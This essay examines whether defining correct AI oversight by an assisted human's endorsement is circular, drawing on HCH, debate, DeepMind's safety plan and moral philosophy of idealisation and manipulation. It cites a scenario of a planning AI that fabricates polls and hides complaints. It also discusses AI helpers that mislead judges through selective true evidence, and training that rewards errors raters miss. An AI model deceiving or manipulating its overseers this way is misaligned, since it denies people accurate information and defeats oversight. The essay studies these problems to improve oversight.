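# Circularity in AI oversight when an assisted judge both defines and decides what is correct

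## What it means to define correct oversight by an assisted human's endorsement

Amplified oversight is the use of AI systems to help people judge the work of other AI systems. It is meant to keep human supervision useful after an AI has become better than its supervisors at the work they are supervising. The more common name is "scalable oversight", but Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, prefer the newer term "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can also mean merely checking more outputs. An amplified overseer is a human judge working with such help: critiques of an answer, a debate about it, or answers to smaller questions on which it depends. The assistance process is everything that shapes the judge's verdict: which AIs help, what they say, in what order, and under what rules.

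Any method of AI oversight needs an account of what makes a verdict correct. For a factual claim, this account is easy to give, even when it is hard to apply. For a value-laden question, one whose answer depends partly on what is good, fair or worth wanting, several researchers have suggested, with varying firmness, that the correct answer is the one a person would give with enough help. In its full form, this is the endorsement definition, under which an answer is correct if and only if an assisted or idealised human would endorse it. The help then both guides the judge towards the correct answer and determines which answer is correct. If the help is bad, it distorts both the verdict and the standard, so comparing the two won't reveal the problem.

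### Why capable AI is hard to supervise

Developers commonly train AI models by having people rate outputs and making highly rated outputs more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AI, gives the example of a person trying to judge a move by the Go program AlphaGo. It also describes a contract of several thousand pages, which expert lawyers would need a very long time to check against their client's intentions.

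The gap already exists in more ordinary tasks, such as fact-checking. Jain and colleagues had people and an AI fact-checker rate 1,918 sentences from the answers of Google's Gemini models. The AI matched the reference labels 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for the individual human raters, whom the team had not chosen for skill at fact-checking.

Raters' random errors would only slow training down, but a blind spot does more damage because training rewards the mistakes that raters miss. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) applies this to AI agents that do safety research, arguing that optimisation pressure concentrates the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

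Researchers have proposed several remedies, three of which recur in what follows.

- **Amplification** builds an answer to a hard question out of answers to easier sub-questions, which a human combines with AI help. Developers then train a model on the combined answers, and that model becomes the helper for harder questions.
- **Debate** sets two AIs to argue before a weaker judge, each trying to expose flaws in the other's case. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than defending one, so that the judge need only assess the flaws that the debaters point out.
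- **Sandwiching** is a way of testing such methods: non-experts supervise a model with help, on a task where the model knows more than they do. Experts, whom the researchers keep out until the end, then score the result.

In each case, a human gives a verdict after receiving AI help, which can mislead them. When Jain and colleagues showed raters the AI's explanation, confidence and proposed label, the raters relied on it too much. Showing them only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. The team could distinguish over-reliance from appropriate trust because it had labels from another source. Without such labels, "relied too much" no longer has an obvious meaning.

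### Christiano's HCH

The best-known attempt to say what a fully assisted human would conclude is *Humans Consulting HCH* (2016), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano imagines a man called Hugh with a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh consults a copy of himself, who consults another copy, and so on without end. The result, called HCH as a recursive acronym for the post's title, forms a tree of copies answering each other's sub-questions.

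Nobody can build the whole tree, so Christiano describes versions that could stand in for it, one of which uses a prediction algorithm P. A comment under the post describes the recursion, in which P first learns to predict the human's answers, then learns at each later stage to predict the previous stage's output. The ideal is the limit of this sequence, which can only be approximated because reaching it would take infinitely many rounds of training.

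Christiano calls HCH the best way, for now, "to precisely specify 'a human's enlightened judgment'", but adds that it has plenty of problems. He hopes that the buildable versions would match the human's enlightened judgment, perhaps as measured by HCH, if that human is cautious and wise enough. His hope depends heavily on that last condition, which HCH does not ensure.

His earlier essay, *Implementing Our Considered Judgment*, has the mathematics. Let J be a function that returns an answer to any question. Let R(Q, J) be the answer Christiano would write down after a few days' work on question Q, with as many calls to J as he liked. J reflects his considered judgment if

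J(Q) = R(Q, J) for every question Q.

Further reflection then leaves every answer unchanged. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists if J may answer at random. The theorem does not guarantee that J is unique or good.

Christiano raises the second worry himself. A four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would be no better than the child's first reaction, and an adult may be in the same position compared with someone wiser. An exhaustive search through possible answers may find one that is very persuasive but not accurate. In the worst case, there might be a "virus" answer V that causes anyone who reads it to answer V to whatever question they were asked. A function that always returned V would satisfy the equation. Christiano thinks this is unlikely and expects that enough scrutiny of one's own reasoning would catch it, but he says that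 the fixed point "doesn't seem like a good one", which is a judgment based on some standard other than the equation.

A smaller example in the same essay shows where such a standard might come from. Suppose Christiano works out who wins a chess position by asking who wins the positions that can follow, and overlooks that play can loop. His answer for position A may then depend on his answer for position B, which depends in turn on his answer for A. It is consistent to say that White wins from both positions, and equally consistent to say that Black does. The essay describes such answers as incorrect because the game is a draw. It can do so because the rules of chess don't depend on anyone's reflection, which makes them an independent reference point for checking the verdicts of the assistance process. If the sub-questions of a dispute about fairness loop in the same way, there may be no such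 reference point.

A practical version of the virus problem appears in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of Christiano's later proposals. According to the summary, repeating the amplification procedure defines "what the overseer would want it to do". The summary also describes the fear that a misleading philosophical argument or blackmail could corrupt one copy of the overseer and spread to the rest. One suggested defence is to show each copy only very small inputs and verify that no possible input of that size can corrupt it. Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably unsafe, which is roughly the difference between two words and seven from a vocabulary of ten thousand. But if repeating the procedure really did define what the overseer wants, a corrupted tree of copies would be as authoritative as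 a healthy one, and there would be no reason to defend against corruption.

### The DeepMind claim of "definitional accuracy"

Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind put this more directly on the Alignment Forum. They argued that people will have to stay involved in oversight because human values define a "slice" of cases in which humans are "definitionally more accurate than non-humans".

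A commenter addressed as Charlie disagreed. He wrote that treating humans as accurate by definition is convenient on easy problems but fails on hard ones. People give different answers in different contexts, and someone has to interpret those answers before they can guide a choice. People also sometimes reject their own answers when asked about them, which would be a paradox if they were always accurate.

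Sophie Bridgers, replying for the authors, distinguished two kinds of accuracy. "Empirical accuracy" is how well actual people, who may lack time or motivation, report their values and work out what follows from them, and it can be poor. "Definitional accuracy" concerns what a human value is. If no human would endorse an AI's action "under the best case empirical conditions", the action is by definition not in line with human values. She conceded that "accuracy" was a misleading word and suggested saying instead that humans are definitionally "the source of information about human values".

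This is weaker than the full endorsement definition because it makes endorsement necessary for alignment without making it sufficient. An action could therefore be endorsed under excellent conditions and still be wrong. Taken literally, the requirement is also very permissive, since it rules out only actions that no human would endorse.

The definition becomes circular when the best conditions for human judgment include help from an AI. Bridgers's list of ways to improve human input includes expert judgment, deliberation, incentives for careful thought, and AI assistance to counter human biases. In her example, people answer a series of questions, an AI turns their answers into a draft constitution for AI behaviour, the people criticise the draft, and the AI challenges criticisms that seem inconsistent with their earlier statements. The people have the final say, but by then the AI has chosen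 how to express their views and which of their objections to dispute. Calling these the best conditions requires already knowing that the AI did its part well.

In his second reply, Charlie agreed that humans are the source of information about human values but rejected the programme of making their judgments more accurate. He noted that some people regard snap judgments as an important part of being human, so correcting for them is not neutral. He also asked how a single scale of accuracy could apply when people's conclusions depend on what they read and how an argument is framed. Instead, he wanted an AI to learn a notion of human values that is robust to inconsistency and disagreement. He added that a committee reviewing an AI's proposals is a physical system, and an AI that could accurately predict the committee's judgments would not need it to meet.

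The paper responds by asking how anyone would know that the AI had learned the right notion, or that its predictions were accurate. People would have to keep evaluating both, because values change and systems drift. This is a good answer to the proposal to replace the committee's meeting with a prediction of its verdict, since the real verdict is needed to check the prediction. But it doesn't settle what the committee should read beforehand. If the committee would approve after one set of briefings and refuse after another, even a perfect forecast of both verdicts wouldn't determine which one counts.

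### How DeepMind's safety plan defines the goal

Shah and colleagues, who include all four writers of the forum post, define the goal of amplified oversight as human feedback on a superhuman AI's output that is as good as it would be if the human understood all the reasons why the AI produced that output and had unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision. They base this goal on a principle they call informed oversight, which holds that knowing everything the AI "knew" when producing its outputs and having "always correctly endorsed those outputs" would be enough to rule out misalignment.

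The sentence presupposes that even a fully informed person could endorse the wrong thing, because the word "correctly" would be redundant if endorsement made an output correct.

Elsewhere, the same document includes endorsement in its definitions. An AI's behaviour is misaligned when it causes harm for reasons internal to the system or its training that its designers would not endorse. Biased human judgments are a problem because they lead to decisions that people would not endorse on deeper reflection. In one scenario, an AI that helps to plan a city wants the same layout in every neighbourhood. It fabricates polls and hides complaints, believing that residents would agree "if they knew better". Shah and colleagues count this as misalignment, partly because people would object if they had all the relevant information. The AI and its critics both appeal to what residents would think with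 better information, but they expect opposite answers. To find out who is right, someone has to inform the residents honestly and ask them, which the AI has prevented.

### Three readings of "a human would endorse it"

It is easy to slide between different uses of endorsement here, and the circularity objection does not bear equally on all of them.

On the **constitutive reading**, endorsement makes an answer correct, and the judge has nothing further to get right. Philosophers have long discussed related views, called ideal-observer theories. Bridgers's use of "definitionally" expresses a one-directional version of this reading.

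On the **evidential reading**, something other than an assisted human's endorsement makes the answer correct, and the endorsement is the best available sign of correctness. The phrases "source of information" and "correctly endorsed" both fit this reading. A source can be misleading, and someone can make it so by interfering with it.

A developer who adopts the **practical reading** makes neither claim. Training needs an aim definite enough for a system to learn, and endorsement is definite enough. HCH mostly fits this reading. A comment under *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* separates the "target", a definition of good behaviour that a system could in principle learn, from "hitting the target", which means learning it reliably. The commenter values Christiano's work chiefly as progress on the target. *Dodging Systematic Human Errors in Scalable Oversight* has a similar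 structure. It treats the human as a function H from questions to probability distributions over answers, and the procedure that consults the human as a machine M. It presents the safety of M(H), even where H is systematically wrong, as a claim that needs support, so safety is a property the procedure might lack.

A developer can avoid the charge of circularity by adopting the practical reading, but cannot then cite high rates of endorsement as proof that the system's answers are right, because hitting a target is no evidence that the target was a good one.

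### The objection in steps

Let P be an assistance process and V(Q, P) the verdict that the judge reaches on question Q after P has run.

1. An answer to Q is correct if and only if it is V(Q, P). (This is the endorsement definition in its plainest form.)
2. The verdict depends on P. With other helpers, or the same material in another order, the same judge would sometimes decide differently.
3. Suppose that P contains a fault, such as a helper that leaves something out, and that the fault changes the verdict from B to A.
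4. By step 1, A is correct.
5. So the fault has not produced a wrong verdict, and no other fault could produce one.
6. Comparing P's verdicts with the correct answers will therefore show perfect agreement however bad P is, and the agreement is no evidence that P is good.

A defender could reject step 3 by arguing that the omission isn't a fault, because P's verdicts are correct by definition. But the defender would then have to accept that a helper's lies to the judge don't make the verdict any less correct. None of the authors above accepts this. Christiano worries about the virus, and the DeepMind team condemns the fabricated polls.

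The better reply is to amend step 1 so that the correct answer is V(Q, P*), where P* is the process under stated idealisation conditions, such as full information and freedom from manipulation, rather than whatever process happens to run. Step 4 then no longer follows, because A is correct only if the judge would also have reached it under P*. But developers only ever run P. If their only way to estimate what the judge would say under P* is to run P again, they will be checking a faulty process against itself. The objection then becomes that wrong verdicts can occur but nobody can find them.

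### An illustration: the night bus

Suppose a town council wants to replace its night bus with subsidised taxis, which passengers book through a phone app. It asks an official to decide whether the change is fair, and gives her an AI helper. The helper's report accurately covers cost, waiting times and a survey of passengers, but leaves out that many regular passengers are hospital cleaners without smartphones, who could not book a taxi. The official approves the change. She would have refused if she had known about the cleaners.

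Suppose first that "fair" means whatever the official, helped in this way, actually decides. Then she has made no error, because her approval makes the change fair. If another helper had mentioned the cleaners, she would have refused, and the change would have been unfair even though nothing about the buses or the cleaners was different. The council can avoid this contradiction only by saying which helper counts, and the definition provides no reason to prefer one to the other.

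If "fair" means what the official would decide with full information and without manipulation, she has made an error, because she lacked full information. But this depends on how the council defines full information. DeepMind's principle requires everything that the AI knew. If the helper had data on the cleaners and left them out, its report fell short of that standard. If it had no such data, the official could know everything the helper knew and still approve, and the omission would count as an error only under a wider condition, such as knowledge of every relevant fact. The council would then have to define "relevant". If a relevant fact is one that would change the official's mind, the council has to go back to the official to find out which facts are relevant.

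Finally, suppose there is a fact about whether the change is fair that doesn't depend on what anybody would decide. Then the approval is an error if the change is unfair. The official could be wrong even with all the information, and she could be right by luck when relying on the incomplete report. People disagree about whether there are such facts about fairness, but not about whether there are such facts about smartphones, since the council could count them.

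The case shows two kinds of circularity. The circularity is **definitional** when the actual verdict is the standard, because the approval then cannot be wrong. Rewording the standard, as the amended step 1 does, fixes this. The circularity is **epistemic** when the approval can be wrong but the council can check it only by consulting the same judge again. Suppose the council adopts the ideal standard, and the official has overlooked something that makes her verdict wrong under that standard. The council asks her whether she overlooked anything, and she puts the question to her helper. The helper works from the same data and replies that she did not, so she confirms her verdict in good faith and the check misses the error.

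Rewording cannot fix that problem. A cleaner who told the council meeting that she had no smartphone would fix part of it, because her knowledge did not come through the helper. She could show that the report was incomplete. Her testimony would inform, but not settle, whether the change would still be unfair if the council lent every cleaner a phone.

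## The philosophical argument: can a standard set by judgement allow the judge to be wrong?

The endorsement definition is a recent member of an old family of theories in moral philosophy. They share one form:

x is correct if and only if judge S, in conditions C, would endorse x.

For an amplified overseer, S is the human judge, and C describes how the assistance process should have gone. Philosophers have argued for decades about what may go into C, mostly without AI in mind. Their arguments bear directly on whether a judge who sets the standard can also fail to meet it.

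Roderick Firth gave the best-known early version in "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952). On his account, to call an act right is to say that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. This observer knows all non-ethical facts, can imagine them all vividly at once, has no personal stake and no particular passions, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth left out ethical facts because an observer who already knew which acts were right could not help define "right".

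Lewis (1989) asked less of the judge. In his dispositional theory of value, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which means having the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. Valuing a thing means wanting to desire it. Lewis wanted the judge to have accurate powers of imagination, as Sobel (2009) observes in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, but did not require her to know every true proposition.

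If C contains no conditions, whatever a person approves of is right for that person. The blog post *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) makes the usual objection that this view makes everyone infallible. Nobody could make moral progress, and reflection would have no purpose. The amended endorsement definition allows the judge to be wrong by adding conditions.

### Wright's test

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro could agree that the gods love all pious acts and no others, yet disagree about why. The gods might love these acts because they are pious, or the acts might be pious because the gods love them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains that the philosopher Crispin Wright calls this the "Euthyphro Contrast". Both sides accept a formula he calls the Basic Equation: x is F if and only if S judges that x is F, under certain conditions.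 The equation leaves open whether S's judgment tracks the truth or determines it.

To decide between the two, Wright proposed a test in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992). Judgment fixes the truth only if the formula meets four requirements:

- People can know that the formula is true by reflecting on the concept, without checking the judge's past record.
- C has real content.
- Whether C holds does not depend on which things are F.
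- Nothing else explains better why judgment and truth agree when C holds.

Colour does fairly well on this test. A thing is red if people with normal eyesight would judge it red in ordinary daylight, and we can describe normal eyesight and daylight without first deciding which things are red. Shape does worse, because a person has to walk round a large object to judge its shape, and her judgment is reliable only if the object keeps its shape while she walks. That condition is about shape, so it breaks the third requirement. Wright thought moral judgment fails in a similar way, because we cannot describe a suitable moral judge without making moral judgments about her.

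Wright requires C to have real content, so C can't just be "whatever it takes for S to judge rightly". If it were, the formula would be true of everything, including facts that don't depend on anyone's judgement. For example, the number of stars in our galaxy is even if and only if an astronomer, given whatever it takes to count them rightly, would judge it even, but astronomers don't decide how many stars there are. A developer makes the same mistake by saying that the correct answer is what people would endorse with good assistance, and that good assistance is the kind that leads people to correct answers. No verdict could conflict with these two statements, so they don't provide a standard.

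Some moral realists, who hold that there are moral facts we can be sensitive to, have hoped to treat value like colour. Jaffro (2015), in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, objects that an agent's response to what seems morally desirable is not a response in the same sense as seeing red. If he is right, the easy case of colour gives the endorsement definition little support.

### The dilemma about the conditions

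Anyone who writes down C faces a choice. In the earlier example, a council official has to decide whether replacing a night bus with app-booked taxis is fair. The council might say that her verdict counts if she gives due weight to the needs of night workers. But whether the change is fair depends largely on how much weight those needs are due, so the council has put part of the answer into the conditions, which philosophers would call smuggling it in.

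The council could instead write conditions that contain no value terms, such as that the official must have two weeks, the passenger data and a quiet room. Anybody can check these. But someone who thinks that the judge's response makes the answer correct must then explain why such conditions should matter at all, a difficulty that Enoch (2005) raised in *Why idealize?*.

In Enoch's example, it makes sense to charge a watch's battery before reading the time because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would do no harm, since whatever the watch showed would be right. Likewise, if the official's endorsement makes the change fair, it is hard to see what the two weeks improve.

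Sobel summarises the answers that Enoch considered and rejected. One is that idealised judgments fit our convictions about particular cases better than actual judgments do. Enoch replied that many theories could fit those convictions, so a theory needs some further reason in its favour. Lewis had suggested another answer, that people already trust their judgments more when they know the options well. Enoch thought this habit comes from a belief in independent facts about value. If so, it supports treating judgment as evidence of those facts, which is not what the theory claims.

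He conceded that a theorist who openly proposes to revise our idea of value, rather than describe it, is in a better position. A developer who adopts endorsement purely as a training target is in a similar position, but still has to explain why the target is a good one.

### Sobel's reply

Sobel defended theories of well-being on which something is good for a person because she would want it if she were informed. He agreed with Enoch that idealisation makes sense only if there is some fact to get right, but argued that this fact is about what an option would be like, not about its value. If a woman longs to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible, she wants a marriage she couldn't have with him. Information belongs in C because it makes her respond to the option as it is. Sobel borrows the phrase "perfect forecast" for this from the Victorian philosopher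 Henry Sidgwick.

He illustrates the point with a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers have her cleanse her palate between samples and make sure she is equally hungry for each. They vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't spoil whichever flavour comes first, and they can run the test double-blind. Each precaution has a reason, and none requires the testers to know which flavour she ought to prefer.

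This answers Enoch well for part of what an assistance process does. If the helper tells the official that taxis arrive within ten minutes when they take forty, she has approved a scheme that doesn't exist. Anyone can find the error by timing the taxis, without relying on the official's opinion of fairness.

The answer applies less fully to the official's decision than to the ice cream. Sobel confined his case to well-being and offered the tasting only as an illustration. The taster is working out what she likes, whereas the official has to weigh a cleaner's long walk home against a taxpayer's money. Even with a perfect forecast of both, the official would still have to weigh them. The forecast may also be impossible. Sobel himself had argued that nobody could accurately sample all her possible first kisses, because after many kisses she could no longer experience one as her first. Enoch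 published a rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

### Carlsmith's search for a privileged procedure

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) describes coming to doubt this kind of view, which had been his best guess about ethics. He agrees that some mistakes are easy to explain. For example, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot built by aliens. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about it in that way.

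Harriet's case is harder. She has a sadistic desire to see a co-worker fail, and she wishes she didn't have it. The sadism and the wish are both desires of hers, and information alone doesn't tell us which should give way, though most people would say that the idealised Harriet drops the sadism.

The difficulty, for Carlsmith, is that people have no separate record of their values. An engineer could give a robot more knowledge without changing the line of code that makes it pursue paperclips, then check that the line was still there. A person has a messy mix of habits, beliefs and wishes, which the idealisation procedure has to turn into a coherent set of values. Nobody can therefore test the procedure by checking whether it preserved the values the person had.

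Carlsmith looks for something that could single out the right procedure. The facts of the world don't seem to, since they don't establish why a calm judgment is better than a heated one. A person's present attitudes might, but then her present opinions about procedure would be infallible. Some people would also choose procedures that kept them permanently deceived.

That leaves the attitudes the person would have after idealisation, but almost any procedure can lead a person to approve of it afterwards. Someone brainwashed into valuing only paperclips could look back on the brainwashing as the moment she understood what mattered. Similarly, an overseer might call a long session with an AI helper excellent, but she would also say this if the session had been bad enough to corrupt her judgement.

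Carlsmith concludes that idealised selves are advisers, and that each person has to decide how far to defer to them. But he leaves room for a weaker standard. He could still call spending his life eating bricks a mistake, because hardly any idealisation procedure would leave him wanting to do that, even if different procedures led to different values. By the same reasoning, an assisted verdict that nearly every plausible set of conditions would overturn is wrong in a sense that doesn't depend on choosing one set.

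A commenter under the essay made a similar distinction, writing that asking what an idealised version of oneself would think is a useful rule of thumb but "doesn't really work as a definition". The commenter suggested improving one's situation in small steps, where the person at each step approves the next. Carlsmith found this reasonable. The process resembles how amplification builds a stronger judge. The commenter also warned that even the apparently simple steps involve value judgments.

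### More time, true information and the best objections

Designers of assistance processes usually have particular conditions in mind, and some of these stand up better than others.

**More time** is easy to state without value terms and to measure with a clock, but it does little to answer Enoch. Carlsmith imagines defining value as what ten copies of him would want after a thousand years of thought, then wonders why not a hundred copies or a billion years. What happens during the time seems to matter more than its length. If two weeks help the official because she discovers facts she had missed, the improvement comes from the information. If they help because she calms down, we still need to explain why her calm verdict has more authority than her angry one.

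**True information** is the best supported of these conditions, with Sobel's argument behind it. It gives a clear reason to condemn a lie, whatever one thinks about fairness. But it is hard to say how much information to require. A person who knew everything would need, in Carlsmith's picture, a brain the size of a galaxy, and her wishes might be incomprehensible to the human she started as. If C requires only relevant information, someone has to decide what is relevant, and the council in the earlier example could not do that without asking the official again. If the same facts lead to different verdicts when the judge learns them in a different order, "fully informed" describes several judges who disagree. More information also won't help her settle a conflict between two things she cares about if facts can't settle it.

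**Hearing the best objections** depends on what "best" means. In chess, the best objection to a move is the reply that refutes it, and the rules determine whether it does. For a question of fairness, the best objection might be the one that does most to lead the judge to the right verdict, but that is another "whatever it takes" condition. Or it might be the one most likely to change her mind, but that would reward rhetoric. Carlsmith describes a novel that reliably turns altruists into egoists and contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist who has only heard about the novel may consider it brainwashing, but after reading it she would call it the best objection to altruism she had ever encountered.

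Carlsmith also discusses Nick Beckstead's suggestion that we borrow the standards of reasoning that work in subjects with right answers. He asks why those standards should carry over to a subject without right answers. Anyone who makes a bootstrapping argument, which infers reliability on values from success on facts, has to answer the same question. A council could avoid defining "best" by letting every resident submit two pages and requiring the official to read them all. An auditor could check that she had read them, but the submissions might not include the most important objection.

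### Manipulation and explanation

All three conditions depend on a fourth, that nobody manipulates the judge. Extra time spent with a manipulator makes the judge's judgement worse. Facts and objections can both mislead when someone selects them for that purpose.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, argued that there may be no way to separate manipulation from explanation without using values. A well-meaning AI that wants to explain something important to a much less capable person will simplify, leave out details it considers irrelevant, stress whatever helps her follow and play down whatever would confuse her, all of which a clever manipulator also does.

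Truthfulness doesn't separate manipulation from legitimate influence, because an AI can manipulate people using only true statements. It could even tell the whole truth and manipulate them through the order of the facts. Armstrong thought the only remaining difference was whether the person ends up with a better understanding. But understanding is hard to measure, and rewarding an AI for producing it means rewarding the AI for putting people into a particular mental state, which is what we wanted to prevent. He still thought developers could ban extreme practices, and that an AI whose values were close to ours would have less reason to manipulate us.

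One person replied that Armstrong had shown only that naive definitions fail, and that it is very hard to prove that no definition exists. This objection is fair, because Armstrong argues that there is no boundary between explainers and manipulators on the grounds that their methods are similar, and somebody might still find a boundary that depends on more than methods.

Another critic objected that teachers also aim at a mental state in their students and manage to test for it. Armstrong answered that some religious groups regard secular schooling as indoctrination. A test may show that pupils have learned the syllabus, but not whether it was legitimate to teach it to them. The same critic suggested defining good explanation and allowing only that, just as security engineers allow only approved programs instead of trying to list every harmful one. Armstrong agreed that explanation could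 be defined, but was not confident that anyone could define explanation free of manipulation.

### Honest evidence that leads to a worse choice

A further reply to Armstrong contains an example that shows why better understanding isn't enough. A person choosing between two options will pick the one with the higher expected return. She believes that option 1 returns 1 on average and that option 2 returns 2. Both estimates are too high, since the true averages are 1/2 and 2/3. But she has ranked the options correctly, so she picks option 2.

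Now a helper shows her many honest observations of option 2 and none of option 1.

| What she has seen | Her estimate for option 1 | Her estimate for option 2 | Her choice | True average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2 | Option 2 | 2/3 |
| Much evidence about option 2 | 1 | about 2/3 | Option 1 | 1/2 |
| Much evidence about both | about 1/2 | about 2/3 | Option 2 | 2/3 |

The change doesn't take much evidence. Suppose that her uncertainty about each option follows a normal distribution with variance 1, and that single observations vary around the true average by the same amount. After n observations of option 2 that average 2/3, her estimate is

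(2 + 2n/3) / (n + 1).

With three observations this equals 1, so the options are tied. With four it is 14/15, and she switches to option 1.

Her beliefs have become far more accurate. The total squared error of her two estimates falls from about 2.03 to about 0.25 once she has seen plenty of evidence. But her return has fallen by a quarter. The person who proposed the example said that doing this on purpose should count as manipulation, even though the helper told her nothing false and made her beliefs more accurate.

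Asking whether the evidence was worth having would not have protected her. Someone who updates her beliefs by the rules of probability never expects, given her beliefs at the time, that free information will make her choices worse. Only someone who knows the true returns, or at least has evidence about option 1, can see that the evidence made her choice worse.

The last column of the table is the reference point. For a value-laden question under the endorsement definition, that column can only contain the judge's own verdict from some preferred row. The natural choice is the bottom row, where she has evidence about everything that matters. With two options, it is obvious what "everything" includes. The official deciding about the night bus had no list of everything that mattered, and although her report was accurate, she could not tell from it that smartphones had been left out.

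### Byrnes's review of attempts to define manipulation

Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, reviewed the proposals he could find for telling good advice from manipulation. He wanted a definition precise enough to build into the motives of a future AI that works somewhat like a human brain, but he found none.

Byrnes begins with the ordinary idea of manipulation. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does, and she presses it, we attribute the press to Bob's will, not hers. This assumes that a person's will has no causes behind it, but even a person's deepest wishes have causes, including what other people say to her. Byrnes expects that the better an AI can model people, the less use it will have for this assumption. He adds that people tend to call an influence "counsel" when they approve of it and "manipulation" when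 they don't.

Several of the proposals compare the person with a baseline. Max Harms suggested, as a stopgap, penalising an AI for any change in a person's values compared with what they would be if the AI did nothing. He admitted that this would discourage harmless acts such as talking about the history of philosophy. Byrnes thinks the problem is worse, since plain facts can also change what a person wants, though he later noted that he may have overstated this.

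Another possible baseline is what the person would conclude after unlimited reflection in good circumstances. The AI would be giving counsel if it moved her towards that conclusion and manipulating her if it moved her away. Byrnes doubts that such reflection has a well-defined result, citing Carlsmith. The proposal is also circular when used with the endorsement definition, because it defines manipulation in terms of the right reflection, and the endorsement definition already relies on the idea of manipulation to determine which reflection counts.

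Byrnes has more sympathy for the idea that an AI should provide information without caring what the person ends up wanting, which fits the ordinary idea of manipulation quite well. He rejects it because he wants AI to explain new and difficult things, and he doesn't believe anyone can do this without caring whether the listener understands. A good explainer notices confusion and tries again, and changing what people believe also changes what they want. The idea might suit a more modest helper, such as one that retrieves documents for a judge, but it doesn't suit debate, where developers reward each debater for winning the verdict.

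Asking an AI to have little impact doesn't help either, because good advice can change a person's life as much as bad advice does. The remaining option is to rely on human opinion about which kinds of influence are acceptable. Byrnes points out that people would have to give this opinion before they are influenced, since a successfully brainwashed person is glad to have been brainwashed. Even then, he worries that an AI with strong aims of its own could slowly shift what society accepts.

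He guesses that no definition useful for this purpose exists. A commenter gave a reason to hope otherwise. They argued that any general intelligence has to break problems into parts, and that whatever works on one part must not take over the rest of the mind to serve its own sub-goal. Capable minds must therefore have some way of preventing manipulation within themselves, and perhaps they all use the same method. The commenter admitted that this argument doesn't identify the method. Byrnes answered that the parts of a human mind aren't separate enough for the comparison to work.

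A developer who writes "free from manipulation" into C is therefore relying, for now, on people's sense of which influence is acceptable. That is a value judgment, but not always a damaging one. Armstrong remarked that concepts like this one depend on some human values but not all of them. A rule against threatening the official expresses a value without deciding whether taxis are fair to cleaners. Such a rule presupposes the answer only when the value behind it is the one in dispute. If the question were whether schools should teach children to doubt their parents' religion, a helper could not avoid manipulation without first taking a side.

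### Treating oversight as a fair procedure

A defender of the endorsement definition can also stop looking for ideal conditions and accept that no right answer exists apart from the process. John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) describes what this would involve.

Suppose several people share a cake, and whoever cuts it takes the last piece. Equal shares are the right result, and the rule reliably produces them, so Rawls called this perfect procedural justice. A criminal trial also aims at a result that is right independently of the trial, which is to convict the defendant only if he committed the crime. But no rules of evidence can guarantee that result, so Rawls called the trial imperfect procedural justice. His example of pure procedural justice is gambling. When people freely make a series of fair bets, no division of the money is right in advance, and whatever division results is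 fair.

Researchers who run sandwiching experiments treat oversight like a trial, with the experts' answers as the right result. The defender proposes to treat oversight of value-laden questions like the bets. No fault in the assistance can then produce a wrong verdict, but the assistance can still be faulty. Similarly, a lottery can't have a wrong winner, but somebody can rig it, and an inspector can find the weighted balls without any opinion about who deserved to win.

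For the night bus, the council might require the helper to hand over all its data on passengers, every affected group to have a hearing, and the official to take two weeks. If the helper withheld its data on the cleaners, it broke a rule, and an auditor who found the data could show this without deciding whether the taxis were fair. This is the best reply available to the circularity objection, because its reference points are facts about the process, which don't depend on the verdict.

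In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) takes a related position on AI in general. He argues that because people hold very different moral beliefs, the central task is to find fair processes for deciding which values to give AI, not to identify the true moral theory.

The reply requires the defender to drop the word "would" from the endorsement definition, because Rawls insisted that people must actually carry out a pure procedure. A gambler can't claim another player's money just because a series of fair bets could have moved it to him. Similarly, an AI that skips the consultation on the grounds that residents would have agreed can't claim that its result is fair, even if it predicted their answers perfectly.

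The defender also can't object to a verdict that followed the rules. If the council never required a hearing for night workers, and everybody followed the rules, the change is fair on this view. A cleaner who disagrees can only say that the rules should have been different, and then someone has to judge the rules. Rawls chose principles of justice by asking what people would agree to if they didn't know their place in society. Carlsmith suspects that methods like this already contain substantive value judgments. Gabriel makes a similar point about methods that learn values from examples of good conduct, since somebody must still decide whose conduct to learn from.

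The circularity has then moved from the verdicts to the rules. This is some progress, because people can argue about a short public list of rules before they know whom the verdicts will favour. But unlike the gamblers, who chose to play, the cleaners did not choose to have a council official and an AI decide about their bus.

Some breaches will be hard to detect. Whether a helper shared everything it knew is a factual question, but the facts are inside the model. A helper may also mislead the judge without breaking any rule. The helper in the two-option example did this if the rules required only honesty. The council could add a rule requiring equal evidence about every option, but a more capable helper might find a way round that too.

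Finally, a developer who takes this view can say that better helpers make the process fairer, as fair dice do for a bet, but not that they make verdicts on values more accurate. That is a problem for a plan like Google DeepMind's, whose goal for amplified oversight concerns the quality of the verdict.

### What a moral realist says instead

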